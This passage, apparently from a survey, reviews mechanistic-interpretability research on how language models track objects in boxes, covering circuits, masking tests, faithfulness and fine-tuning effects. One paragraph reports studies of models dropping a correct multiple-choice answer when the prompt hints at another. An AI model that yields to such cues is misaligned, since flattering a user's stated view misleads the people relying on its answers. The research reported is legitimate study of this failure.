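Prakash and colleagues checked the route with a form of attention knockout. They blocked one token from attending to another in every layer, then unblocked the layers one at a time to see when accuracy recovered. The last token depended on two earlier tokens. It read the question's box label in earlier layers and the correct object in later ones. The label in the question depended on the earlier mention of the same label. Blocking the last token from attending to a random earlier token did not reduce accuracy. These results match the path patching results on where information moves, but they don't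 show what that information is.

### Testing what the heads carry

To identify the information, the researchers used desiderata-based component masking, a method from Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*. A desideratum is a requirement that the right components should meet. It consists of many triples, each with an original prompt, an alternate prompt, and the target answer the model should give to the original once those components receive their activations from the alternate. The method gives every candidate component a weight w between 0 and 1 and mixes its two outputs:

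output used = w · (output on the original) + (1 − w) · (output on the alternate)

Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together to make the target answer more likely, with a penalty for each patched component. The weights are then rounded to 0 (patched) or 1 (left alone). Because the weights change together, the method can find components that have an effect only as a set, which patching them one at a time would miss.

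The components a search selects depend heavily on its requirements. Davies and colleagues looked for the components of LLaMA-13B that copy the value of a variable x to the last token in sums such as x + y. They first required only that patching from a prompt with a different x should produce that prompt's answer. This selected ten late MLPs, which met the requirement in 93% of new cases. But when the alternate prompt differed only in its operation, such as minus for plus, the patched model kept its original answer in only 11% of cases. These MLPs probably write the finished result of the sum, which depends on both x and the operation. Davies and colleagues then also required that patching from a prompt with a different operation should not change the answer. This selected nine attention heads and one MLP, which met the two requirements in 84% and 82% of cases, and did about as well on multiplication,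 which was not in the training data.

Prakash and colleagues defined three requirements for the box task. Their illustration uses three boxes instead of seven. The original prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, then asks about Box X, so the correct answer is "document". The alternate prompt puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and its question varies:

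| Information tested | Box in the alternate question | Target answer to the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The object itself | B | cup |
| The box label | Y | pot |
| The object's place | C | cross |

In the position test, the question in the alternate prompt is about the third box. If a head's output encodes that position, patching it into the original run should make the model output "cross", the third object in the original prompt. "Cross" does not appear in the alternate prompt and Box C does not appear in the original, so only position connects the question to the target.

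The researchers trained a separate mask for each requirement in each group and tested the selected heads on 500 new examples. All 40 Group A heads met the object requirement. Five of the seven Group B heads and 14 of the 20 Group C heads met the position requirement. Group D met none of the three requirements, so its name, Structure Reader, is based only on its attention pattern. In their conference slides, Prakash and colleagues call its function a mystery.

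The position test cannot detect the reflexive mechanism from the previous section, in which the last token receives a direct pointer to the answer. A pointer to "computer" would match nothing in the original prompt, because that word does not occur there. The heads in Groups B and C may therefore carry information besides position.

### What "position" refers to

Place in the list could mean several things, such as the number of tokens or the number of boxes before the object. Prakash and colleagues altered the alternate prompt in eleven ways, patched the position-carrying heads of Group B, and counted how often the model named the object at the expected place. Nine of the results are:

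| Change to the alternate prompt | Expected object named |
|---|---|
| No commas between the clauses | 38% |
| Extra words between object and box | 38% |
| Unrelated text at the start | 35% |
| Unrelated text at the end | 34% |
| An eighth box and object at the end | 31% |
| An eighth box and object at the start | 25% |
| Three more boxes named before the right clause | 20% |
| A denial in the right clause ("the wheel is not in Box G") | 18% |
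| The right clause reversed ("Box C contains the disk") | 16% |

Extra words and missing punctuation did little damage, which suggests that the signal does not depend on a token count. Adding a box at the start did more damage than adding one at the end. In the example with a box added at the start, the question was about the fifth of eight boxes, and the researchers treated the fourth of seven as the expected answer. A model that numbers the boxes from the beginning would give the fifth instead. Prakash and colleagues speculate that the model does this, and that it also tracks how the text relates the object to the box. Tracking that relation would explain why a denial or a reversed clause weakened the signal.

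These percentages are low even in the best cases. Llama-7B answers only 66% of ordinary questions correctly, so even a perfect patch might not get far above that, but 38% is still well below 66%. Other heads probably also carry information about the answer's position to the last token.

### Later checks on the four groups

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), a team that includes four of the same researchers, re-examined Group A in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They built an AI agent that describes what the parts of a known circuit do, and compared its descriptions with published ones. For the box circuit, the agent's descriptions of several heads did not match the label "value fetcher", so the researchers tested all 40 heads on 500 prompts.

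Only 12 of the 40 heads attended most strongly to the correct object in at least half of the prompts. The best did so in 90% and the worst in 2%. When each head's output was projected onto the vocabulary, the top-ranked token for five heads was a wrong object from the prompt more than half the time. The model's mistakes cannot fully explain this, since it errs on only about a third of such prompts. A third test was more favorable to the original label. Replacing a head's output with one from another prompt raised the probability of the right object by at least 1% in only 3% to 18% of cases, so few of these heads regularly lower the probability of the right object.

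The masking result for Group A therefore looks less decisive than "all 40 heads" suggests. Prakash and colleagues trained each mask to minimise

loss = −logit(target) + 0.01 · Σ(1 − w)

Each additional patched head adds 0.01 to the loss, so patching a head lowers the total loss if it raises the target's logit by more than about 0.01. A head can do this without reliably attending to the right object.

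The division into four groups has better support. Haklay and colleagues swapped the weights of pairs of heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should change little. They summarised the results in a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are more interchangeable within their group than across groups. The published groups scored 0.17 and random groups −0.24. The published groups' score is modest, but it shows that heads in the same group are similar in function.

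In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same design in CodeLlama-13B, with four groups at the same kinds of token. Their Group B also passed on an object's position rather than its identity. They suggest that Group D binds each object to its box, which could also be the function of the unexplained group in Llama-7B.

### Faithfulness and completeness

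To score the circuit, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output and measured accuracy on 500 prompts. The circuit answered 66% correctly, the same as the full model, so its faithfulness is 0.66/0.66 = 1.00. Ten random circuits with the same number of heads at each token averaged 0.00. Guessing among the seven objects would give 0.14, so the random circuits were no longer selecting among the objects. They are a weak comparison because almost any model would fail with nearly all of its attention outputs replaced by averages.

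For completeness, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model:

| Heads removed | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Random subsets of the circuit (average of ten) | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Group A | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Group B | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Group C | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Group D | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The low figures for the full model are good evidence that it normally uses these heads, since removing a small part of its attention ruins its performance. But the circuit is incomplete. Without Group B, the full model still answers 23% of the questions correctly, while the circuit answers almost none. Prakash and colleagues suggest that other heads also take part, or that backup heads take over when these are removed, as happens in GPT-2 small. They tested only the removal of random subsets and whole groups, and did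 not run the worst-case search that exposed gaps in the GPT-2 small circuit.

The model has no substitute for Group C, which connects the question's box label to its earlier mention. Group D is the least certain part of the account. The full model loses only 8 points without it, and eight of the 20 Group C heads are in layers 1 to 8, too early to use Group D's output. These eight must rely on something else at the earlier "F", such as the output of heads that the circuit leaves out.

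### What a faithfulness of 1.00 means

A score of 1.00 means that the circuit is as accurate as the full model, which answers 66% of the prompts correctly. It doesn't show that the circuit fully explains the model's behavior, because the two could be right on different prompts. At that accuracy, both could be right on as few as 32% of the prompts. The real overlap is probably much larger because the circuit is part of the model, but Prakash and colleagues do not report how often the two give the same answer.

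The circuit also doesn't explain the model's mistakes. Path patching selected heads that raise the probability of the right answer, and pruning kept only those that improve accuracy, so heads that push towards a wrong object were likely left out. Some such heads do seem to exist. A larger circuit of 175 heads, found in a fine-tuned version of the model, scored 77% when applied to Llama-7B, for a faithfulness of 1.17. Averaging away the other heads made the model better at the task. The smaller circuit may therefore have a faithfulness of 1.00 because the helpful heads it lacks are offset by the harmful heads that the ablation switched off.

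All 32 MLP layers also stay intact at every token. The score shows which attention heads the model can do without on this task when every MLP works normally, not that 72 heads could do the task alone. The circuit does not explain what the MLPs contribute, such as whether they help turn a clause into a place in the list.

Accuracy is also coarse, because it measures only whether the right object ranks first. If the full model gave "apple" a probability of 0.60 and the circuit gave it 0.30, both would count as correct as long as no other token ranked higher. Wang and colleagues used a finer measure for GPT-2 small, the average difference in logits between the right name and the wrong one. By that measure, their circuit reached 87% of the full model's performance.

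The choice of ablation could also shift the score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that the GPT-2 small circuit scored systematically lower when the ablated heads received activations from another prompt instead of an average, and that its score rose with the number of prompts averaged. Prakash and colleagues used averages, so using another prompt's activations might give Llama-7B's circuit a score below 1.00.

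## What fine-tuning changes in entity tracking

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B are versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on synthetic arithmetic problems, and both answer 82% of the seven-box questions correctly, compared with 66% for Llama-7B. It is not obvious why they improved, since the arithmetic data has nothing to do with objects in boxes. Not all fine-tuning produces this gain, since Vicuna-7B, which was fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared, scores 67%.

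Prakash and colleagues tested whether arithmetic training builds a new circuit for entity tracking, changes what the heads in the existing circuit do, or makes those heads better at the same jobs. They concluded that fine-tuning enhances the existing mechanism. They have good evidence that the old mechanism survives, but their findings explain less than half of the improvement.

### The old circuit inside the tuned models

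The same 72 heads from Llama-7B were tested in each tuned model, again with every other head's output replaced by its average. Goat-7B's developers used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. FLoat-7B was tuned on the same data without LoRA.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy of Llama-7B's circuit | Faithfulness |
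|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored 0.01 or less, so the tuned models still use the original heads. In Goat-7B, these heads alone outperform the full Llama-7B model.

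The faithfulness of 0.89 overstates how sufficient the old circuit is, because most of that score reflects performance the model already had before fine-tuning. Goat-7B gained 16 points over Llama-7B. The old circuit accounts for 7 of those points, and the other 9 depend on heads outside it. In FLoat-7B, the old circuit accounts for 6 points and heads outside it for 10.

Prakash and colleagues therefore repeated the whole search in the two arithmetic models and found circuits of 175 heads each:

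| Group | Heads in Llama-7B | Heads in Goat-7B | Shared with Llama-7B | Heads in FLoat-7B | Shared with Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fetches the object) | 40 | 68 | 27 | 68 | 27 |
| B (passes on the position) | 7 | 28 | 6 | 29 | 7 |
| C (detects the position) | 20 | 40 | 16 | 40 | 15 |
| D (function unknown) | 5 | 39 | 5 | 38 | 5 |
| Total | 72 | 175 | 54 | 175 | 54 |

They describe the new circuits as approximately a superset of the old one. This overstates the match, since 18 of the 72 original entries are missing, 13 of them from Group A. But the overlap is far above chance. Goat-7B's Group A has 68 heads, and 68 heads drawn at random from the model's 1,024 would include only about three of the 40 in Llama-7B's Group A.

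The growth from 72 to 175 heads may partly reflect how Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuits, though they suggest that fine-tuning inserted additional components. They chose the size of each group of heads by hand before pruning, and started with 90 heads in Llama-7B but 200 in each tuned model. A search that started with 200 heads in Llama-7B might also have ended with a larger circuit. Many of the extra heads also seem to have been useful before fine-tuning, because Goat-7B's larger circuit outperforms the full Llama-7B when run inside it.

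With only the 175 heads of Goat-7B's circuit active, Llama-7B scores 0.77 and Goat-7B 0.81, so the gap between the models shrinks from 16 points to 4. The heads outside the circuit seem to lower the score in Llama-7B but not in Goat-7B, so fine-tuning may have helped partly by reducing this interference. Prakash and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the evidence for it is mixed, because FLoat-7B's circuit raises Llama-7B only to 0.69.

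The tuned models also seem to have more ways to retrieve the object. Removing the 40 Group A heads from Llama-7B cuts its accuracy to 0.19, while removing the larger Group A of 68 heads leaves Goat-7B with an accuracy of 0.41 and FLoat-7B with 0.51. Removing the same heads from the FLoat-7B circuit alone cuts its accuracy to 0.08, so most of FLoat-7B's remaining accuracy comes from heads outside the circuit.

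### Whether the heads kept their jobs

To check whether fine-tuning changed the heads' function, Prakash and colleagues took the heads that had passed the object and position tests in Llama-7B and patched the same heads in the tuned models. In all of them, Group A still carried the object, and Groups B and C still carried its position. The position heads performed about as well in Vicuna-7B and Goat-7B as in Llama-7B, and better in FLoat-7B. Group A improved in all the tuned models, by up to 20% in Goat-7B.

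They then trained new masks on the 175-head circuits and again found the object in Group A and the position in Groups B and C. From this they concluded that the additional heads have exactly the same functions as the old ones. The counts support only a weaker claim. In the fine-tuned Goat-7B, the masks selected 56 of the 68 heads in Group A as carrying the object, but only 15 of 28 in Group B and 18 of 40 in Group C as carrying position. In Llama-7B's circuit, they had selected about 70% of the heads in Groups B and C. Just over half of the heads in Goat-7B's Groups B and C have no demonstrated function, and neither does any head in Group D, which grew the most. The tests also cover only the object, the box label and the position, so they would miss a head that had learned to do something else.

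### Cross-model activation patching

To find out which step improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two prompts, while this version uses one prompt and two models:

1. Give Goat-7B a box prompt, such as one that ends "Box F contains the", and save the outputs of the chosen heads in one group of its circuit.
2. Give Llama-7B the same prompt.
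3. Overwrite the outputs of the same heads in Llama-7B with the saved ones, and let the rest of Llama-7B run normally.
4. Compare Llama-7B's accuracy with its usual 0.66 and with Goat-7B's 0.82.

Patching activations from Goat-7B into Llama-7B can only work if both models encode information in compatible ways, which is plausible because Goat-7B started as a copy of Llama-7B. Patching the Group A heads raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of Goat-7B, and patching the Group B heads also raised it substantially. The results were similar with FLoat-7B as the source.

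Prakash and colleagues conclude that the tuned models transmit better positional information and fetch a better representation of the object. The Group A result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because these heads write the object into the last position. If Goat-7B has found "apple", its Group A outputs already contain "apple", and copying them into Llama-7B gives it the answer. Llama-7B would improve even if fine-tuning had not changed the heads and they were only receiving better information from earlier layers. The Group B result is more informative because those heads carry a position rather than the object. With a better position signal, Llama-7B's own later heads find the right object more often, so part of its original weakness must have been in the earlier steps.

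*Weight Patching* (2026) draws the same distinction in general terms. Patching activations between models identifies where information starts to affect the output, but that location may only collect or route the results of changes elsewhere. Researchers have to patch weights to find where the change itself is stored.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, did this for a different behaviour. Language models often abandon a correct answer to a multiple-choice question when the prompt includes a cue such as "I think the answer is B". In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, resetting eight heads to their outputs without the cue undid 69% to 92% of these switches. Copying the base model's query and output weights for such heads into the fine-tuned model barely changed how often it switched answers, so the relevant change was not in those weights. For the last stage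 of training, much of the change was in lower layers. When Gupta and colleagues exchanged attention patterns between successive versions of a model in the six layers just below the heads that read the cue, each version moved 61% to 73% of the way towards the other's behaviour. Prakash and colleagues did not run a comparable test on weights, so it is unclear whether Goat-7B's value fetchers improved or only their inputs did.

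Patching between models also needs controls, since a mixture of two models may behave unlike either. In *Represented but misread* (2026), copying states from a fine-tuned model into its base model shifted the base model's score by more than the difference between the two models' scores. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a sensible control. It first copies activations between models on the same problem to measure the disruption from changing models, then subtracts that effect. With this control, a small test on 15 pairs of arithmetic problems gave no sign that training had changed how the model represents a carried digit.

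### How general the gain is, and the effect of code

The improvement from arithmetic training depends on the form of the box task. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) compares Llama-7B with FLoat-7B on the original version, in which the model sees two worked examples and must list the contents of every box. Unlike Prakash and colleagues' prompts, this version names the box before its contents in both the description and the answer, so a model can copy the earlier text if nothing has moved.

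| Operations affecting the box | Llama-7B | FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 89.3% |
| One or more | 4.3% | 5.9% |

FLoat-7B did worse than the other model when copying was enough to answer. It did slightly better when a box's contents changed, but neither model beat a baseline that guesses among the objects mentioned with the box. The gain from 0.66 to 0.82 is therefore best described as an improvement in finding an object that has not moved, in a format that rules out simple copying.

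Training on code has a clearer effect. Kim and colleagues compared base models with versions trained further on large amounts of code. Code Llama did better than Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-Coder did better than DeepSeek at 7 billion. These gains were consistent when the contents of a box changed. The gains were small for the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama and for CodeGemma. The amount of code may explain part of the difference, since DeepSeek-Coder was trained on about 2 trillion tokens and Code Llama on about 500 billion.

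In the same comparison, additional training on mathematics did not consistently improve entity tracking. At 34 billion parameters, Llemma, which continues Code Llama's training on mathematical text, scored 47.9% on boxes whose contents had changed, compared with 45.5% for Code Llama. Training to follow instructions helped base models, especially small ones, but had mixed effects on models already trained on code.

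Differences in the training data complicate the comparison between code and mathematics. One of the mathematics datasets was about 1.5 gigabytes, much smaller than the code data, and some of it was synthetic or in the form of instructions. Kim and colleagues suggest that code helps because programmers have to keep track of the values of variables, which is plausible but untested. Their accuracy scores also don't show what code training changes inside the model. Tang and colleagues found four groups of heads in CodeLlama-13B similar to those in Llama-7B, but did not trace CodeLlama's base model, Llama 2 13B, so they cannot say whether the groups were there before the code training.

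### Strengthened, wrapped or rewired

In studies of other tasks, the evidence that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms is clearest when the base model can already do the task. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the name task from the first section ("John handed a drink to"), which it already did well. They measured the right name's lead over the wrong one in logits. After three passes through the data, the newly identified circuit produced a lead of 11.5, of which the original heads alone supplied 9.3. After 100 passes, the lead was 26.7, of which the original heads supplied 26.3.

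Some heads changed roles. One that normally acted only when other heads failed began copying the name even when they worked, and its contribution to the answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Fine-tuning also strengthened heads that lower the score of the right name. Chhabra and colleagues then trained the model on examples with wrong names. This mostly damaged the existing copying heads, and a few passes through correct data restored them.

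Fine-tuning can also put a thin layer of new behaviour over an ability that stays intact. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, call this layer a wrapper. They trained small transformers to count how often a letter, almost always "a", occurs in a string, and then fine-tuned them to count "b". In the fine-tuning data, the number of b's was always one more than the number of a's. The models learned a shortcut, apparently counting the a's and adding one, which failed when this pattern did not hold. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's. Models that had practised counting b's often enough before fine-tuning, and whose fine-tuning data included exceptions to the pattern, counted the b's instead of using the shortcut.

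Jain and colleagues found something similar in models trained to write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then retrained them to write twists again. After 30 steps of retraining, 81% of the stories from one such model had a twist, compared with 31% from a model that had never learned to write them. The fine-tuning had hidden the ability without deleting it. The original mechanism also survived in Goat-7B, although fine-tuning raised that model's accuracy on boxes instead of hiding the ability.

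The findings differ for tasks that the base model does badly. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, trained models of 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters on arithmetic. Full fine-tuning raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy from 18% to 79% on sums and differences of numbers up to 300. They extracted a circuit at each stage of training by keeping the 5% of connections with the highest estimated effect, then counted how many components and connections entered or left it. Connections changed two to three times as much as components, relative to the size of the initial circuit, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by reconnecting existing parts.

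Some of that ratio comes from the measure itself. A component drops out of the circuit only when all its connections do, so a circuit can be expected to keep a larger share of its components than of its connections, even under random changes. For example, if a head has ten connections in the circuit and fine-tuning replaces nine of them, the head is still in the circuit.

A practical test by Wang, Hu and colleagues is more convincing. They gave more trainable parameters to the five layers whose connections had changed most. Accuracy on sums up to 300 was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose five layers at random, and selecting layers by how much their connections changed also gave better results on the other four tasks. The changes in connections therefore partly indicate where the model has to learn.

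This finding is consistent with the box results. Prakash and colleagues identified heads but left all of each head's connections in place, so they could not have detected changes in those connections. Goat-7B could use most of the same heads as Llama-7B, with those heads reading from partly different sources. The base models also differed in initial ability, since Llama-7B already answered two thirds of the box questions correctly, while Pythia-1.4B failed most of the arithmetic.

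Overlap between circuits has to be compared with chance, especially when the circuits are large. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, first with supervised fine-tuning (imitating given answers) and then with reinforcement learning (rewarding correct ones). The circuit after supervised fine-tuning kept 52% of the heads in the original circuit, and the circuit after reinforcement learning kept 68%. But each circuit contained about half of all the heads, so random selections of the same sizes would share about 46% and 51% of the original heads, respectively. The overlap was therefore only about 6 percentage points above chance after supervised fine-tuning, compared with about 17 after reinforcement learning.

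Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, also found differences between training methods when they trained small Qwen models on mathematical reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning added many heads to the circuit, and most of them stayed. Reinforcement learning added fewer, and the set kept changing with the reward. It is less certain whether the new heads are important. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a stronger model's reasoning, switching off some of them lowered the score on a mathematics competition from 30.0 to 26.6. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the same kind of intervention raised the score from 40.0 to 53.3.

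A mechanism that lasts through most of training can still become less important near the end. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed the name task through the training of OLMo-2-1B. It measured the circuit's necessity, meaning how much performance the model loses without the circuit. Necessity stayed between 50% and 70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage at about 4 trillion, then fell to between 9% and 13% after a short final stage on 51 billion tokens of curated text.

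## When the contents change: adding, removing and swapping

The circuit in Llama-7B answers questions about boxes whose contents never change. If the prompt then includes "Put the watch into Box F", the model has to combine the opening description with every later sentence that affects the box. Most mid-sized models do this badly, although Kim and colleagues found that further training on code can help.

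Given the prompt "The cup is in Box 1, the book is in Box 2. Put the watch into Box 1. Move the book in Box 2 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the", a model could reach the answer (the cup, the watch and the book) in two ways. In incremental tracking, it updates a representation of every box after each sentence, so it has the state of the whole scene before the question. In late gathering, it leaves the information from each sentence in place and collects what concerns Box 1 once the question names that box.

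Early evidence seemed to favour incremental tracking. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) used linear probes to read entities' current properties from two older models, BART and T5, and concluded that these models partly simulate how a situation develops. However, later work traced most of the probes' accuracy to trivial cases, as Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) point out in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*.

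### Probing for the state of every box

Tang and colleagues looked for both strategies in CodeLlama-13B, with supporting experiments on the smaller Gemma-2-2B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B. Their prompts describe seven numbered boxes with up to three objects each, followed by up to 12 operations that put, remove or move objects. They took the vector at the final "the" and trained a linear probe for each of 100 possible objects, in three versions:

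- A global probe predicts which of the seven boxes holds the object, or that none does. Guessing succeeds about 12% of the time.
- A local probe predicts whether the object is in the box the question names. Guessing succeeds about 50% of the time.
- A mention probe predicts whether the prompt mentioned the object at all.

If the model tracked the boxes incrementally, the global probes should work, because the state of every box would be available whichever box the question is about. When scored only on objects that the prompt mentioned, the global probes for CodeLlama-13B stayed below 0.3, while the local probes reached nearly 0.9. The mention probes also did well, so the vector seems to encode which objects the prompt has mentioned but not where they all are. Llama-3.1-70B gave a similar result.

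The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 exists partly because the local probes have an easier task. If a prompt mentions nine objects and three are in the queried box, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 67% of the time. By a stricter count, the local probes detected 63% of the objects in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were actually in it.

These figures are still much better than those from earlier positions. Tang and colleagues also trained probes on the box label inside each operation, to see whether the model had worked out that box's contents up to that point. These probes detected 29% of the objects, and only 13% of their predictions were correct. The model therefore seems to assemble a box's contents only after the question. But they tested only the last layer, where the vector in the middle of a text mostly serves to predict the next word, so they could have missed a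 state held in the middle layers.

CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B seem to process the relevant sentences in parallel, rather than working through the operations one by one across the layers at the final "the". If they worked one by one, the box's earlier states should be readable in lower layers than its final state. No such order appeared, even though the test used only prompts that the model had answered correctly.

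A weakness of these experiments is that the models often failed at the task. When a box was not empty after one operation, CodeLlama-13B gave its complete contents only 12.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B was correct 28.8% of the time with one operation, counting empty boxes, and 91.3% when the prompt included two worked examples. The probes used prompts without examples, so their results for the larger model come from a setting where it usually failed.

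### Adding an object

A sentence such as "Put the watch into Box 1" works much like another entry in the opening list. Tang and colleagues traced one circuit in CodeLlama-13B for objects in the description (106 heads) and another for added objects (118 heads). Both have the four groups of heads known from Llama-7B. The circuits share a fair number of heads in Groups A and B, which fetch the object and pass on its position at the last token, but few in Groups C and D, which act at the box labels.

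Different heads can still do the same job. To test this, the researchers replaced one group of heads in one circuit with the corresponding group from the other, and measured how often the right object still ranked near the top. Group D was the most interchangeable, although the two circuits share few Group D heads. The researchers also isolated the directions that carry an object's position to the last token. Directions found for described objects worked just as well for added ones, and vice versa. The results were similar in Gemma-2-2B, except that its Group C heads were not interchangeable.

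Having two places to retrieve from causes errors when the box holds objects from both. On prompts with a single addition, the first object CodeLlama-13B favoured was correct 91% of the time, but it listed the full contents only 19% of the time. It often named either the described objects or the added ones, but rarely both.

### The removal tag

Removal is harder to trace, because patching is used to find components that promote an answer, and a removal should make an answer disappear. Tang and colleagues therefore compared the logit of an object after a removal sentence with its logit in the same prompt without that sentence. The sentence raised the logits of most objects in the prompt, but it raised the removed object's logit much less, so that object fell in the ranking.

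The same happened, to a lesser extent, when the object was removed from a different box than the one in the question. For example, the prompt might remove the apple from Box 1 when the question is about Box 0. "Apple" was already a wrong answer before the removal, but the removal pushes it further down relative to the other wrong answers. This suggests that the model suppresses the object itself rather than its link to one box.

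To find the source of the suppression, the researchers trained probes to classify each object-box pair as absent, present or removed. The probes worked both at the object's token in the removal sentence and at the box label. Their accuracy fell steadily at the box label as the prompt went on, but stayed about the same at the object's token.

They then tested which of the two signals the model uses. They took 100 prompts that each had one removal and that CodeLlama-13B had answered correctly, and erased the directions the probes relied on, at one position and one layer at a time. Erasing them at the object's token in an early layer made the model wrongly name the removed object. Erasing them at the box label did not, even when the researchers did it in many layers at once or pushed the vector towards "present".

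The tag that matters is therefore on the object, and it amounts to "the hat is gone" rather than "the hat is no longer in Box 0". Erasing the "present" signal at the box label made the model leave out the added object and keep the others, so an addition, unlike a removal, does tie the object to a particular box.

A move combines a removal tag on the object with a "present" tag at the label of its new box. It is unclear why the removal tag doesn't rule out the object when the question is about the new box. Perhaps the object's link to that box is strong enough to outweigh the tag.

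The global suppression does not seem to come from training on code. It also appeared in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which had no special code training, though not clearly in Llama-2-7B.

### Failures that the tag predicts

In the standard prompts each object occurs in only one box, so removing it from that box and removing it from the whole scene lead to the same answer. A benchmark of such prompts cannot detect the flaw. Tang and colleagues wrote prompts in which the two answers differ.

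Suppose the hat is in Box 3 and the prompt ends "Remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 contains". The hat was never in Box 0, so the instruction changes nothing and the answer should include the hat. But if the model attaches its tag to "hat" regardless of which box the sentence mentions, the tag still lowers the hat's rank when the model lists the contents of Box 3, and the model leaves the hat out.

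The researchers ran 300 prompts of this kind and 300 of each of two other kinds. The failure rate below is the share of prompts in which the model wrongly dropped the object. The last two columns show the share of those failures that the researchers repaired by erasing the tag at the best single layer.

| Prompt | Correct answer includes | Failures, CodeLlama-13B | Failures, Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
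|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3; remove it from Box 0; ask about Box 3 | hat | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill; remove the pill from Box 0; ask about Box 3 | pill | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1; put it in Box 0; ask about Box 0 | peach | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The hat prompts are ambiguous, because an instruction to take the hat out of a box it is not in looks like a mistake, and a careful human reader might assume that the writer meant Box 3. The pill prompts are not ambiguous in this way, so their failure rates are clearer evidence. Some of the pill failures may have other causes, since CodeLlama-13B often leaves out objects anyway, but most disappeared when the researchers erased the tag.

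The peach prompts also require the model to track order, because the later sentence has to take priority. Erasing the tag repaired few of CodeLlama-13B's failures here, and Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also fails to put the two operations in order. Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed on these prompts, so it must have some way of letting a later addition override an earlier removal. Its 50% repair rate is based on only a handful of failures.

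The researchers did not find a circuit for removal. They tested whether the removal sentence passes on the object's position, as descriptions and additions do. If it does, copying the sentence's activations from a prompt that removes an object at a different position should make the model suppress the object at that position. This worked at most about 15% of the time, so position is not the main signal. Nobody has identified the heads that read the tag and lower the object's rank.

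### Swapping two boxes

An instruction to swap the contents of two boxes does not name any objects, so the model has to work out which objects are affected. Oh and Demberg studied this in Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. In their example, Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The model is told to swap the contents of R and S and asked what Box R contains, so the correct answer is "sock".

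Call the binding IDs of the three pairs 0, 1 and 2. A model that tracks incrementally would rewrite the pairs straight after the swap, tying the sock to Box R and the rabbit to Box S. In the late version, which the researchers call retrieval-conditioned rebinding, the pairs stay as they were and the swap only changes which ID the model looks up:

ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, ρ(2) = 2

The question names Box R, whose ID is 0. The model applies ρ, gets 1, and fetches the object with ID 1 in the original description, which is the sock.

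Patching single positions in Gemma-2-9B provides the first evidence for the late version. Information about the sock went directly from its original mention to the final position, while information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence and the question. If the model had rewritten the pairs, the sock should have reached the answer through an updated representation of Box R.

The researchers also copied activations at the full stop after the swap sentence from a prompt with different pairings. This changed only the answer about the box in the question, not the answers about all three boxes. Copying activations at the final colon had a stronger effect for every box, but this is expected under any account, because the final position must contain whatever determines the answer. The weak result at the full stop is more informative, though a rewritten state could also be spread over several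 tokens. The findings held with five boxes and with an extra, irrelevant swap.

Oh and Demberg then used path patching to look for the heads involved, following the procedure for the Llama-7B circuit. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 heads remained after pruning. Heads in Group D pass on information about the swap, and Group C heads use it to attend to the box whose contents Box R received. Group B heads bring the resulting binding to the final position, where Group A heads use it to attend to "sock" and raise its logit. They also looked for a fifth group that supplies the original binding, but none of its heads in Gemma-2-9B remained after pruning. Heads outside the circuit, or information already in the residual stream, may supply it instead.

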